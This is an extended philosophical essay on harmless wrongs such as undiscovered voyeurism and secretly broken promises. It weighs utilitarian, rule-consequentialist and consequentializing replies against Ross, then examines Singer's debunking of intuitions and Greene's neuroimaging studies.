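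Chan (2023), in *David Boonin, Dead Wrong*, points out that we can condemn the affair without accepting any of this. A deontologist might say that Carol broke a promise, whether or not she harmed Bob. Someone who thinks that honest relationships are good in themselves might say that Bob is worse off because he lacks one, whatever he desires. Infidelity is a poor test case because the broken promise could explain why we judge it wrong, as in Ross's argument. The voyeur case avoids this problem because the voyeur has made no promise.

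The utilitarian can count an unfelt harm, but we can outweigh it by adding benefits, as Ross did when he raised the rival good. Suppose the frustrated desire for privacy harms the guest by 50 units and each viewer gains 1. A lone voyeur then does more harm than good. But if he puts a hidden camera in the room and sixty discreet viewers enjoy the pictures, the balance is 60 − 50 = +10, and utilitarianism implies that he should install the camera. Most people would say that the extra viewers make things worse, so the unfelt harm doesn't explain their judgment that the voyeurism is wrong.

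Some utilitarians would refuse to count the viewers' pleasure. John Harsanyi, for example, excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism and malice from his version of the theory. That exclusion might cover the camera case, though a voyeur may not wish his victims harm, and napping in a comfortable bed is not an antisocial pleasure. If the only objection to the pleasure is that someone had no right to it, the theory relies on the judgment it was supposed to explain.

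A similar problem affects Joseph Raz's broad definition of harm, which Tahzib quotes in *What Is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle*. Raz thinks we harm someone if our act leaves him worse off than he *should* be, even if it leaves him no worse off than before. On this definition the voyeur may well have harmed the guest, but we can't say so until we know what the voyeur owed the guest.

Suppose instead that the guest doesn't care who sees him, so no desire is frustrated, and that the voyeur can't know this. The voyeur still seems to have behaved badly, but it is much less clear that he wronged this guest. Some people will feel that he only did something that would have wronged almost anyone else. So the victim's desires do seem to matter, even if adding them to a total gives the wrong answers. Timmerman doubts that Boonin's argument will persuade readers who don't already share Boonin's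 judgment about Bob. A hedonist who thinks that Bob and Rob have equally good lives is one such reader.

### The chance of being caught

A hedonist can reply more simply that spying is dangerous. If the guest has a 1% chance of finding out, and finding out would lower her well-being by 1,000 units, the expected loss is 10 units, which is reason enough to watch the film instead.

Risk explains some harmless wrongs. *Robust Rights and Harmless Wronging* (Bowen 2022) describes a woman who plays Russian roulette with her sleeping housemate as the target. The gun doesn't fire, and the housemate is no worse off. Bowen proposes that people can have rights against acts that could easily have left them worse off, though he doesn't think that exposing someone to a risk itself harms them. The woman could easily have killed her housemate, so on his view she violated a right even though she did no harm.

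Bowen himself sees a limit to this idea. He would pay little or nothing to avoid a risk that he knew would not come about, and he suspects that such possibilities stop mattering once we know they are merely possible. If the woman knows for certain that the gun is empty, what she does is no longer an outrage, though it may still be a nasty joke. But most people will still object to what the voyeur does, even if he has no chance of being discovered and is certain of this. The risk reply therefore explains the objection to roulette but largely fails to explain the objection to voyeurism, at least if people can really believe in a voyeur whom nobody could catch.

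*Rights, Harming and Wronging* (Kurki 2018) connects rights to harm more loosely, requiring only that breaking the duty would *typically* be bad for the right-holder. Spying on people is typically bad for them, so a single harmless case of voyeurism doesn't remove the right against it. This seems sensible as an account of rights. But a utilitarian who judges each act by its own consequences can't use it without explaining why the typical case should govern an untypical one, and anyone who explains that has moved towards a theory about rules.

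### Trespass that does the victim good

Some cases leave the victim better off, which makes hidden harms harder to find. Douglas (2025), in *What Does It Take to Trespass on a Person's Body?*, imagines a doctor who injects him with a vaccine without asking and without his noticing. The vaccine works, it has no side effects, and the doctor's motives are excellent. Douglas thinks the doctor has still infringed his right against interference with his body. The infringement needs a justification, but the doctor may have one, and in that case it was permissible.

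In another of Douglas's cases, a houseguest has too much oxygen in his blood, which is damaging his organs. While he sleeps, his host sucks most of the oxygen out of the room from outside, and this corrects the damage. She never touches him, but Douglas still thinks she had good reason to ask first. He thinks the best explanation is that she was about to interfere with the guest's body.

A utilitarian can answer that asking is useful, because people often know things about their own health that others don't. To rule out this reply, suppose that two hosts have the same complete medical information and that both guests would say yes. One host asks and the other doesn't bother. The medical results are identical, and neither guest's desires about their health are frustrated. The second host still seems to have made a decision that wasn't hers to make. This feeling is weaker than in the voyeur's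 case, though, and it may vanish if a guest would find the question ridiculous.

Douglas also gives a neater pair of cases. A lion is loose in the neighborhood, and Ingrid wants Jarvis to be alert enough to run. She can tell him about the lion, which will make his stress hormones rise, or she can produce the same rise by stimulating his adrenal glands with radiation. Suppose he is equally frightened and escapes either way. The radiation seems to trespass on his body, but the warning doesn't. Neither risk nor frustrated desire obviously explains this difference, since we can stipulate that the radiation is safe, and Jarvis wants to get away from the lion.

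The line is harder to draw than this pair of cases suggests. Douglas's minimal account covers touching someone or significantly altering their body by a route that doesn't pass through their mind. Waving a hand so that it stirs the hairs on someone's arm is too slight to qualify. But suppose a man plays the sound of frying onions to a sleeping guest and she produces more saliva. The account excludes this because the sound works through her mind, although it seems no different in principle from stimulating her salivary glands with a magnet. If we widen the account to cover hidden or irresistible influences, it may also forbid wearing perfume on a date. Douglas leaves the problem unsolved. A consequentialist could say that intuitions this hard to systematize are a weak basis for rejecting a theory, but the difficulty of the onion case doesn't cast doubt on the clear ones.

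### Doing wrong and wronging someone

If harm doesn't explain these verdicts, perhaps the acts are wrongs *to* somebody. In *What the Utilitarian Cannot Think*, Nelson (2015) argues that utilitarians cannot accommodate this idea, even when they correctly condemn the acts. He uses a real example. In December 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland. A woman who had come to JFK airport to meet the flight learned that it had gone down with her daughter on board, and she collapsed screaming. Camera crews fought for pictures of her, and CNN showed the pictures almost immediately.

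Nelson grants the utilitarian that the filming caused pain, that it showed bad character, and that it was impermissible because some other act would have done more good. But the utilitarian cannot say that the crews wronged *her*. For a utilitarian, they failed to produce the best total well-being, and that failure has no more to do with her than with anyone else whose well-being counts toward that total. We think the crews owe her an apology, but if they merely failed to maximize utility, it isn't clear to whom they should apologize.

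Nelson disputes the obvious answer, that the crews wronged her because she lost the most. He argues that losing her daughter had already hurt her so badly that the cameras made little noticeable difference. He then removes even that difference by supposing that the shock kills her instantly, before she notices the cameras. She feels no pain from the filming, yet the crews still seem to have wronged her.

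A utilitarian could use Boonin's theory to reply that the broadcast may have harmed her even though she died, because she surely wanted strangers not to film her like that. But this only shows that she, too, lost something. Suppose the footage also ruins a Pan Am executive, who loses more than anyone else. She is still the one to whom the crews owe an apology. Nelson's claim still holds in this case because it concerns how the act relates to her, and no list of gains and losses contains that relation. Nelson thinks it would hold even if broadcasting the pictures were justified, for instance because they roused people against terrorism. Ross said much the same about justified promise-breaking.

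Mill thought a utilitarian could account for this. He says in the last chapter of *Utilitarianism* that injustice involves a wrong done to some "assignable person", and he explains rights as claims that society should protect because doing so is useful. Nelson regards such rules as a useful fiction that lets utilitarians copy the judgment without really making it. This fairly describes what a utilitarian would have to say, but not every utilitarian will mind. Nelson admits that he has no argument against those who don't, beyond Bernard Williams's complaint that utilitarians have "too few thoughts and feelings to match the world".

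### Is the intuition mistaken?

Doyle's *Privacy and perfect voyeurism* (2009) argues that covert watching is not wrong if nobody ever discovers or publicizes it, and that attempts by Stanley Benn, Daniel Nathan and James Moor to show otherwise all fail. Doyle thinks voyeurism that comes to light can do grave harm and, to that extent, deserves severe punishment. He also admits that it is hard to give up the intuition that undiscovered watching is wrong.

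We may condemn voyeurism even when a philosopher tells us that a particular case is harmless, because we formed the habit in a world where voyeurs get caught. No change to the story can fully rule out this explanation, because it concerns the person judging rather than the case. Ripstein's example of a stranger napping in someone else's bed provides some evidence against it. If the owner consents and everything else stays the same, the objection disappears, although the physical consequences are the same. So people aren't simply reacting to strangers in beds. But in ordinary life, strangers who ask permission are also much less dangerous than those who don't, and our habits of judgment could reflect that difference too. Experiments on harmless taboo violations provide more direct evidence than further stories can.

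*Voyeurism and lustful fantasies* (Pruss, 2012) compares "x-ray" goggles that show people naked under their clothes with computerized ones that only make a very accurate guess from the visible evidence. Pruss considers using the x-ray goggles a clear violation of privacy and asks whether using the computerized ones is much different. The comparison might show what the intuition about voyeurs depends on. Suppose the two pictures match exactly. If only the x-ray goggles seem wrong, then what matters is access to the actual person, as Ripstein's view would lead us to expect. If both seem equally wrong, the objection may be to the wearer's attitude. In that case, as Thomson suggested about the pilot, perhaps the fault lies in the person looking and not in what he does to anyone.

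## Consequentialist theories that try to match the verdicts

Some consequentialists would welcome the view that the fault lies in the voyeur rather than in his act, because it lets them agree with most people that something is wrong while keeping their theory of right acts. Others say that their theory condemns the act itself. There are five main ways to argue this, and the same two cases show how they differ.

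The broken promise comes from J. J. C. Smart's *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* (1956). Smart imagines promising a friend who is dying on a desert island that the friend's fortune will go to a jockey club. After his rescue, only Smart knows about the promise, and a hospital could do more good with the money. If we keep Ross's figures, the jockey club would do 1,000 units of good and the hospital 1,001.

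The other case is the motel voyeur whom nobody will catch. He would get 10 units of pleasure from a film and 11 from watching the guest, who will feel nothing either way. The simplest utilitarian theory implies that the money should go to the hospital and that the voyeur should watch the guest.

### Blaming the person

Smart accepts that he ought to give the money to the hospital. He admits that he would be reluctant to lie about the dying man's wishes, that his habit of keeping promises would weaken a little, and that in practice he would almost certainly keep this one. He adds that if you found out he had broken it, perhaps from a note washed ashore in a bottle, it would be rational for you to condemn him. Condemning someone is an act with its own consequences, and condemning people who break promises generally does good.

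The same reasoning can favor praising a wrong act. In Smart's example, a man dives into a river near Berchtesgaden in 1938 and rescues a stranger, who turns out to be Hitler. Smart thinks the rescue was wrong because of what followed, but he would praise the rescuer. Praise encourages courage and benevolence, which might lead the man to save someone like Churchill next time.

Sidgwick had already said in *Methods of Ethics* that a utilitarian may admire a disposition worth encouraging while disapproving of what it led someone to do. A utilitarian can plausibly do the reverse with the voyeur, and criticize his disposition without condemning his act. His spying did no harm, but a willingness to spy on strangers for pleasure usually leads to harm, so we have good reason to discourage it. Doyle's *Privacy and perfect voyeurism* defends undiscovered watching on similar grounds.

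The promise case is harder to handle this way. Someone who gives money to a hospital because he cares about the patients has a trait that utilitarians want to encourage. They can criticize his readiness to trust his own calculations over his promise, but that readiness, though dangerous in most people, is less so in someone who calculates well.

Blame of this kind is also odd. Mason sees "a fundamental error" in giving consequentialist reasons for holding a person responsible. If the man who helped the hospital asked what he had done wrong, an honest critic would have to say, "Nothing, but condemning you will encourage other people to keep their promises." Saying this aloud would probably not encourage anyone to keep them. Defenders can answer that resentment is useful even when nobody thinks about its usefulness, so we can go on resenting people as we do now. That may be true, but it means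 that the theory works best when people aren't thinking about it. The theory also leaves out part of the ordinary verdict, since most people who object to the broken promise think that the act was wrong, whatever they think of the man.

### Firm rules for people who miscalculate

R. M. Hare argued in *Moral Thinking* (1981) that people should not usually think like utilitarians. He distinguished two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, people follow firm, fairly simple principles and feel guilty when they break them. At the critical level, they use utilitarian reasoning to choose which principles to live by and to settle conflicts between them. A well-brought-up person keeps his promise to the dying man because he doesn't see it as something to recalculate.

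Smart thinks we should rely on rules in this way because we often have no time to calculate, and because we calculate badly when our own interests are involved. For example, an unhappily married man considering divorce will probably exaggerate his own misery and underestimate the harm to his children.

Following a firm rule can do more good than judging each case separately, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 100 times in his life, a man thinks he could do one unit more good by breaking a promise. He is right 90 times, so breaking those promises would gain 90 units. The other ten times he has overlooked something, and breaking the promise would do 20 units of harm, or 200 in all. If he acts on his calculations, he leaves the world 110 units worse off than if he keeps every promise. Because he can't identify the ten mistakes in advance, he does best to keep every promise, even though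 he gives up 90 real gains.

The voyeur has even less reason to trust himself, because he wants to believe that nobody will catch him. Gerald Foos may well have believed that nobody would catch him, but he later told a journalist about his spying.

Hare's theory can explain why good people reject both acts without hesitation, and why they still reject them when a philosopher assures them that nothing will go wrong. A disposition that gave way to such assurances would be of little use in ordinary life. But in the case as described, the calculation is correct, so at the critical level giving the money to the hospital is still better by one unit. The theory therefore implies that a good person would keep the promise, and that he would do slightly less good than he could have.

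Sidgwick held that an act can sometimes be right if done secretly and wrong if done openly, and that this opinion should itself be kept fairly secret. *Utility, Publicity and Manipulation* (Piper, 1978) explains why utilitarians are in this position. If a man's neighbors know that he is a utilitarian, they can work out when he will make an exception to the usual rules, so his exceptions are no longer secret. He must either avoid close relationships, which would have bad consequences of its own, or hide his convictions. The dying man would have taken little comfort in his companion's promise if he had known that his companion thought this way.

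Piper argues that the problem would persist even in a society of utilitarians, if its members didn't know that the others were utilitarians too. Each of them may follow ordinary moral rules partly because he thinks other people believe in them. If they all discovered that nobody believes in them, chaos might follow, so anyone who found out first would have a utilitarian reason to keep quiet.

Smart himself would spread the doctrine as widely as possible, because he thought that the hydrogen bomb was a greater danger than a rising divorce rate and that utilitarian thinking made for good sense in international relations. This is a reasonable argument about public policy, but it doesn't help the man on the island. Defenders of Hare have a better answer. If the survivor's rule is firm, he will keep the promise even when nobody can check, so the dying man can know his philosophy and still trust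 him. The survivor then has to believe that the hospital would be the better choice and not act on this belief. People do manage something similar, as when a recovering alcoholic turns down a glass of wine that would probably have done no harm, but it is less clear that many people could treat all of morality this way.

### Judging acts by the best code

For rule consequentialists, rules are part of what makes an act right. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes, an act is right if it accords with the code that would do the most good if the vast majority of people accepted it. According to the encyclopedia, the version in Brad Hooker's *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000) gives verdicts very close to those of common sense.

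The question "What if everyone did that?" has two senses, a distinction Smart borrows from A. K. Stout. In the causal sense, the question is whether my act will lead other people to do the same. On the desert island it won't, because nobody will hear about it. In the hypothetical sense, the question is what would happen if they did, even though they won't. Rule consequentialism judges acts by a question of the hypothetical kind, so secrecy doesn't excuse the survivor. If the accepted code let people break a promise to the dying whenever nobody else knew about it, such promises would comfort no one.

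This also gives the best explanation so far of why the voyeur acts wrongly. One undiscovered act of watching affects nobody, but if a society's code permitted undetectable watching, people would know, and every motel guest would have reason to wonder whether someone was watching. The act is therefore wrong even if the voyeur has no other faults and the guest suffers no hidden harm.

Smart thought it "monstrous" to follow a rule when you know that breaking it would do more good. He imagined a nautical almanac that gives a ship's true position 99% of the time. A navigator with no time to spare should use it, but if he has calculated the position directly and is sure of a different result, it would be absurd to steer by the almanac. Smart calls the moral equivalent "superstitious rule-worship". The survivor who knows exactly what each gift would do seems to be in the same situation as this navigator.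 Philippa Foot, who was not a utilitarian, also found the move to rules unsatisfactory. She thought much of utilitarianism's appeal came from the idea that we can never be right to prefer a worse state of affairs to a better one, and accepting a rule that forbids the better outcome means giving up that idea.

Smart's other objection, which Oxford University Press' *Study Questions* put to students, is that adding a rule to do whatever has the best results would make the theory collapse into act utilitarianism. A series of small amendments would have the same effect. "Keep your promises" seems to do less good than "Keep your promises, except secret ones to people who wanted to endow a jockey club." If people always applied such exceptions correctly, each would improve the results, and the code would end up permitting exactly what act utilitarianism permits.

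Hooker's theory considers what would happen if people *accepted* a code, including the effort of teaching it and the mistakes they would make in applying it. A long list of exceptions is hard to learn and easy to abuse, and we would all feel less secure if we knew our neighbors had learned it. Simple rules would probably do better, with the exception Hooker includes for preventing disasters. Under such a code, the survivor must keep his promise even if breaking it would produce one more unit of good, but he may break it to stop an epidemic, much as Ross would say.

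Hooker's answer to the charge of rule worship is more radical. He argues that rule consequentialism fits our considered judgments at least as well as its rivals and unifies them under a single principle. Because he doesn't start from a commitment to maximize the good, he avoids the inconsistency that Smart objected to, which was to hold that commitment and still stop short of the best act. But Hooker therefore relies on the same convictions as Ross, and the choice between them depends on which theory explains those convictions better. Ross can say that the survivor owes it to the dying man to keep his promise. For Hooker, the basic explanation is that people in general do better under a code that requires this, which seems a roundabout reason for keeping a promise to one particular person.

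### Counting the broken promise as bad

Ideal utilitarians still judge each act by its own outcome, but they can count the act as part of that outcome. A. C. Ewing, for example, held that lying and promise-breaking are bad in themselves. Breaking a promise then makes the outcome worse even if it has no bad effects.

Let *d* be the disvalue of breaking the promise. Keeping it is worth 1,000 and breaking it is worth 1,001 − *d*, so the survivor should keep it whenever *d* is greater than 1. The simple model of Ross's theory gave the same threshold for *w*, the weight of the promise. More generally, if the hospital would do *G* units of good, Ross's theory favors the promise when 1,000 + *w* > *G*, and Ewing's favors it when 1,000 > *G* − *d*. These are the same condition if *d* = *w*. With both set at 50:

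| Good the hospital would do | Ross: keep / break | Ewing: keep / break | Both theories say |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,050 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 950 | keep |
| 1,001 | 1,050 / 1,001 | 1,000 / 951 | keep |
| 1,050 | 1,050 / 1,050 | 1,000 / 1,000 | either |
| 1,051 | 1,050 / 1,051 | 1,000 / 1,001 | break |

The theories give the same verdict in every row and differ only in their reasons for it. Ewing holds that the promise matters because breaking it makes the world worse, while Ross holds that it matters because the survivor made it.

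When utilitarians appealed to the effects on public trust, Ross could answer by increasing the good that breaking the promise would produce. That doesn't work here, because an increase large enough to change Ewing's verdict also passes the threshold at which Ross himself accepts breaking the promise. Ross could insist that his 1,001 units were meant to include every kind of good and evil, so that the 50 has already been subtracted. But then he has to say that the promise has further weight, beyond the badness of breaking it, and it is doubtful that anyone who thinks about the island case can tell the two apart.

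The voyeur case fits the same pattern. If each act of watching has a disvalue of 5, watching the guest is worth 11 − 5 = 6, which is less than the film's 10. This also handles the hidden camera case, which was a problem for the theory that the guest suffers a single unfelt harm. Each of the sixty viewers adds one unit of pleasure and five of disvalue, so the total is −240, and each additional viewer makes the outcome worse.

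A consequentialist who takes this approach should be able to say what is bad about watching. *What Peeping Tom Did Wrong* (2011) lists harmful consequences, deceit, and the violation of religious, legal and conventional norms. Deceit is a good candidate, since calling the act deceitful doesn't presuppose that it is wrong. Appealing to the violation of a *moral* norm would be circular, because the outcome would then be worse only because the act was wrong.

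### Can an act be good or bad in itself?

Ross denied that acts have the kind of value this reply requires. He wrote that paying a debt is in itself "no addition to the sum of values in the universe". He distinguished an act, the thing done, from an action, the doing of it from a certain motive. He thought that acts can be right or wrong, but that only a motive can make what someone does good or bad in itself.

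Orsi (2012), in *David Ross, Ideal Utilitarianism, and the Intrinsic Value of Acts*, finds Ross's reasons inconclusive. He uses Ross's own method of comparing imaginary worlds to consider two worlds with the same amount of pain, one where the pain comes from violence and one where it comes from natural causes. We know nothing about the attackers' motives, and nobody benefits from the violence. Ross has to say that the two worlds are equally good, though most people would prefer the one without violence.

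Orsi makes a similar comparison with promises. In one world, people keep their promises because they believe God demands it. In the other, they break their promises because they believe God demands that, and God makes up for the disappointment so that everyone is just as happy. Orsi thinks the first world is better. This comparison is less convincing than the one about violence, because it is hard to know how far to trust our reactions to a world in which God compensates people for broken promises.

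In *Foundations of Ethics*, Ross conceded that the fulfillment of a promise is a good, because it is fitting for an observer to be pleased about it. But he insisted that it is good because keeping the promise was right, whereas an ideal utilitarian says that keeping the promise was right because its fulfillment is good. Orsi doubts that either side can win this argument. Asking what moves a good person doesn't settle it, because he is moved simply by the fact that he promised, and defenders of both theories can appeal to that fact. Both theories also have an unexplained starting point, since Ross doesn't derive the duty to keep promises from anything else and Ewing doesn't derive the badness of breaking them.

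Some philosophers have tried to explain where the value of acts comes from. Oliver Johnson suggested that telling the truth is good because it belongs to a way of life "fitting" for human beings. Orsi replies that "fitting" sounds very much like "right", which would concede the argument to Ross. He advises ideal utilitarians to skip such explanations and rely on examples. This is a fair reply to Ross, who also relied on examples, but examples like the desert island can't decide between the two theories if *d* can always be set equal to *w*.

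### One broken promise to prevent two

Ewing's theory and common sense can give different verdicts when a case involves more than one promise. Suppose that Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking one of his own. All three promises are equally important, and everything else is equal. If each broken promise has a disvalue of 50, the outcome is worth −50 if Abe breaks his and −100 if he keeps it. Under Ewing's theory he should break it, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, the common-sense view is that he should keep it. Orsi notes that Ross never discussed a case like this. Ross's theory can still give the common-sense verdict if Abe's duty of fidelity concerns his own promises and not promises in general.

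To match this verdict too, some consequentialists let the ranking of outcomes depend on who is acting. If Abe should count his own broken promises three times over, he compares −150 for breaking his promise with −100 for keeping it, so he should keep it. A bystander, who counts all three promises equally, can still hope that Abe breaks his. On the same kind of ranking, the voyeur should still watch the film even if two other motel owners will each spy on a guest unless he spies on one of his.

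Defenders of the multiplier argue that people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves, which they don't have for what other people do. Bernard Williams, one of utilitarianism's best-known critics, argued for this special responsibility on quite different grounds.

Once rankings can vary in this way, a consequentialist can copy almost any moral theory. Philosophers call this *consequentializing* the theory. Dreier (1993), in *Structures of normative theories*, does it by building whatever features of an act the original theory considers relevant into the act's consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises absolutely, a broken promise gets a negative weight that no amount of other good can offset. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, argues that the method works for every plausible non-consequentialist theory. The most mechanical version requires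 no views about value. It simply ranks the outcomes of acts the original theory permits above the outcomes of acts it forbids.

### Could any case refute such a theory?

If the ranking is made to fit the verdicts, no verdict can count against it. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, describes the worry that if every moral theory has a consequentialist version, then saying that right acts maximize the good means only that right acts are right. The same method works in the opposite direction. *Going Algorithmic* describes "deontologizers", who promise a non-consequentialist equivalent of every consequentialist theory. One could even turn Bentham into a Kantian by assuming that an act shows proper respect for humanity if and only if it maximizes pleasure, but it would be strange to take this as support for Kant.

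Dreier accepts much of this. He compares a theory and its consequentialist twin to temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit, which are two ways of stating the same fact. He thinks the more important division is between theories that give everyone the same aims and those that give different people different aims. On this view, the disagreement between Ross and Ewing over the desert island looks like a choice of notation, but accepting the view means giving up the claim that consequentialism explains something Ross could not.

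Brown replies that consequentialism does exclude some theories, provided that "the good" is one thing which everybody ought to maximize. Every possible outcome then has a place in a single ranking, and an act is right if and only if no available alternative ranks higher. Brown proves that a moral theory fits this definition exactly when it meets three conditions:

- **Agent neutrality.** Two people who face the same set of possible outcomes may bring about the same ones.
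- **No moral dilemmas.** At least one option is always permissible. A theory that absolutely forbids violating rights fails this condition if someone can face a choice in which every option violates a right.
- **Dominance.** If one option is right and another wrong in some choice, the second cannot become right in a different choice where the first is still available.

Brown illustrates dominance with a theory that permits any act producing at least 80% of the well-being that the best option would. If the options produce 120, 100 and 80 units, the threshold is 96, so the option worth 100 is right and the option worth 80 is wrong. If an option worth 60 replaces the one worth 120, the threshold falls to 80, and the option worth 80 becomes right even though the option worth 100 is still available. No single ranking can produce both verdicts, because the option worth 80 would have to rank below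 the option worth 100 in the first choice and equal to it in the second.

Brown thinks these limits are good news for consequentialists, because they show the theory has some content. They also show which cases can test it. The desert island case involves one person and two options, so a single ranking can match either verdict. The case can refute Bentham's theory, or any other that fixes the value of a broken promise in advance, but not consequentialism in general. Abe's case can test consequentialism in general, because any ranking on which he should keep his promise gives him a different aim from Bert's and Carl's, and a theory with such a ranking isn't consequentialist on Brown's definition.

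Portmore and others who take these agent-relative theories seriously answer differently. They want to show that one of the theories is true, so they can't simply derive the ranking of outcomes from the verdicts. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (Schroeder 2017) separates the question of whether we *can* consequentialize a theory from the more important question of whether we *should*. For Portmore, one outcome ranks above another for a person if that person ought to prefer it, and we have opinions about what people ought to prefer that don't depend on our opinions about how they ought to act. For example, if Sergio can rescue only one of two groups from drowning, I may think he ought to save the larger group and still think I ought to prefer that he save the smaller one, because my child is in it.

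Such opinions can conflict with the verdicts the theory is trying to match. Suppose we think that a mother ought to turn her daughter in to the police, but also that she ought to prefer the outcome in which she doesn't. Portmore's theory can't accommodate both judgments, so accepting it means giving up one of them. If this happened often, we would have reason to reject the theory. His version can therefore be refuted, but only by someone who can judge what a person ought to prefer without first deciding what that person ought to do.

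Critics say this is often impossible. Ross and E. F. Carritt argued that if we think a broken promise is bad, it is only because we already think breaking it is wrong. Christopher Howard makes a related complaint about a case where the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. Killing the sixth person seems wrong because of what you would do to that person. Howard thinks the consequentialist has to explain this wrongness by your preference for keeping your own hands clean, which sounds self-indulgent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the defender's reply that you ought to respect the sixth person, and so ought to prefer not to use that person as a means. On this view, the killing is wrong because you ought to have this preference.

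The reply puts the victim back into the explanation, but it is not obvious what the preference adds. Why should the voyeur prefer the film, if he would enjoy watching the guest more and she will never know? The natural answer is that he has no business looking at her. A consequentialist can accept that answer and say that it explains the preference, which in turn explains why he shouldn't look. Ross would say that the answer already explains why he shouldn't look, without the preference.

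## The case for trusting principles over verdicts on cases

Consequentialists who adjust their ranking of outcomes to fit the verdicts accept that a moral theory ought to fit those verdicts. Peter Singer, a utilitarian best known for his work on animals and global poverty, disagrees. In *On the Appeal to Intuitions in Ethics* he called the view that we must test theories against our intuitions "so evidently erroneous". If he is right, a utilitarian can admit that it seems wrong to break a promise to a dying man, or to spy on a motel guest, without changing the theory.

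Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, defends this position with evidence about where intuitions come from. He begins with the usual form of argument against utilitarianism. H. J. McCloskey, for example, imagined a sheriff who can stop a mob from lynching half a dozen innocent people by framing one innocent man. According to the argument, utilitarianism may imply that the sheriff should frame him, but we know that this would be wrong, so utilitarianism is false. Singer agrees that the argument works as long as nobody challenges the verdict, but he thinks we now know enough about the origins of such verdicts to challenge many of them.

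### Singer's argument, step by step

His main example is a pair of cases with equal outcomes. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one case, you can throw a switch that sends it down a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, you are on a footbridge above the track and can stop the trolley only by pushing a very large stranger in front of it. Either way, one person dies instead of five, but most people say you should throw the switch but not push the stranger.

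Many philosophers have looked for a principle that justifies both answers. One suggestion is that pushing the stranger uses him as a means, while throwing the switch uses nobody. But suppose that the side track loops back toward the five, and the trolley will stop only because it hits a large man lying on the loop. Diverting the trolley now uses this man as a means, and most people still approve of it. Singer thinks there is probably no such principle to find. His argument runs roughly as follows:

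1. People answer the two cases differently because the thought of pushing someone to his death provokes a strong emotional reaction, and the thought of throwing a switch does not.
2. Humans evolved this reaction in small groups, where people could hurt one another only at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling.
3. It makes no moral difference whether someone kills in a way that was possible a million years ago or in a way that became possible two hundred years ago.
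4. The difference between the two answers is therefore no evidence of a moral difference between the two acts.
5. Many other verdicts that philosophers hold against utilitarianism have similar evolutionary or cultural origins.
6. The judgment that five deaths are worse than one does not.
7. We should therefore trust the judgment about numbers, and not reject a theory because it conflicts with the verdicts.

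Step 5 extends the argument from trolleys to promises. Singer traces our ideas of fairness and obligation to reciprocity, which we share with other social animals. A monkey that picks parasites off another expects the same in return, and may attack or scorn a monkey that never returns the favor. Animals that helped indiscriminately would lose out to cheats, so natural selection favored those that could recognize cheats and get angry with them. If humans inherited that anger, we should expect people to condemn a broken promise even on Smart's desert island, where breaking it does no harm.

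Singer supports step 6 with David Hume's remark that people have no natural love of mankind as such. Evolution explains why, since we share more genes with our relatives than with strangers, and people who help us are worth helping, but concern for someone merely because he is human brought our ancestors no advantage. So Sidgwick was not just expressing an inherited feeling when he wrote that the good of one individual matters no more than the good of any other. Singer cautiously calls Sidgwick's claim a "rational intuition". He admits that it is hard to say what makes a moral judgment rational, but he thinks the only alternative is moral skepticism.

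### What Greene's experiments found

Step 1 comes from the psychologist Joshua Greene. In *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, Berker (2009) describes Greene's studies in detail and then disputes the conclusions Greene and Singer draw from them. According to Greene's dual-process theory, two kinds of mental process compete to produce a moral judgment. Emotional processes are fast and push us directly toward or away from an act. The processes he calls "cognitive" are slower and more flexible, and they handle information that doesn't by itself push us either way. Greene proposed that emotional processes drive typically deontological judgments, such as the judgment that you may not push the stranger, and that cognitive processes drive typically consequentialist ones. This reverses the traditional association of Kantian ethics with reason and of utilitarianism with sentiment.

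The theory predicts that stories like the footbridge case will produce more activity in brain areas linked to emotion. It also predicts that people who approve of pushing the stranger will answer more slowly than people who don't, because they have an emotional reaction to overcome.

Brain scans are too noisy for a comparison of just two stories, so Greene and his colleagues used about sixty. Some had nothing to do with morality, such as whether to steer a harvester toward ten bushels of turnips or twenty. The researchers called a moral story "personal" if the act would seriously injure a particular person or group and did more than deflect an existing threat onto someone else. They summed this up as "me hurt you". The footbridge case is personal, but the switch case isn't, because the trolley was already a threat. People lay in a scanner, read each story, and pressed a button to say whether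 the act was "appropriate". Nine people took part in each of two experiments published in 2001, and 32 more in a study published in 2004.

Personal stories produced more activity in several areas that researchers link to emotion, including the medial prefrontal cortex and, in the larger study, the amygdala. Impersonal stories produced more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the parietal lobe, which people use for abstract reasoning and working memory. People took an average of 6.8 seconds to answer "appropriate" to the personal stories and 5.0 seconds to answer "inappropriate".

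The brain results have held up better than the reaction times, which Greene's team averaged over all the stories together. An invented example shows why that is a mistake. Ten people read one of Greene's stories, about an architect who considers pushing his hated boss off a building. All ten answer in 3 seconds, nine with "inappropriate" and one with "appropriate". They then take 7 seconds each over the footbridge case and split five to five. Approval takes no longer than disapproval in either story, yet the six approving answers average (3 + 5 × 7) ÷ 6 ≈ 6.3 seconds, and the fourteen disapproving ones average (9 × 3 + 5 × 7) ÷ 14 ≈ 4.4. The gap appears only because almost everyone quickly condemns the architect.

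Greene's team later acknowledged that they found no reliable difference when they left out stories like the architect's. In 2009 another group reanalyzed the original data and found that it contradicted the prediction. This matters for Singer because he relied on the reaction times to argue that some people feel the emotion and then reason their way past it.

Other findings are mixed. In a 2008 study, consequentialist answers to hard personal dilemmas took longer when people were also doing another demanding task, as the dual-process theory predicts, but those answers didn't become less common. Patients with damage to an emotional area of the brain gave more consequentialist answers than other people, but some of them also had damage to an area that Greene considers cognitive. Many patients of this kind also run their own lives disastrously, which makes them awkward models for moral judgment.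 Activity in the posterior cingulate, another area linked to emotion, predicted *consequentialist* answers to personal dilemmas. Berker still thinks that something like the dual-process theory may well be true.

How the stories were sorted is a more serious problem. In an example by the philosopher Frances Kamm, five people sit on a giant revolving tray in the path of a trolley. You can push the tray to swing them to safety, but the tray will crush a bystander. This counts as "me hurt you", yet Kamm thinks you may push. Guy Kahane and Nicholas Shackel asked five moral philosophers to classify Greene's stories. A majority classified only 26% of the personal stories and 45% of the impersonal ones as setting a deontological option against a consequentialist one.

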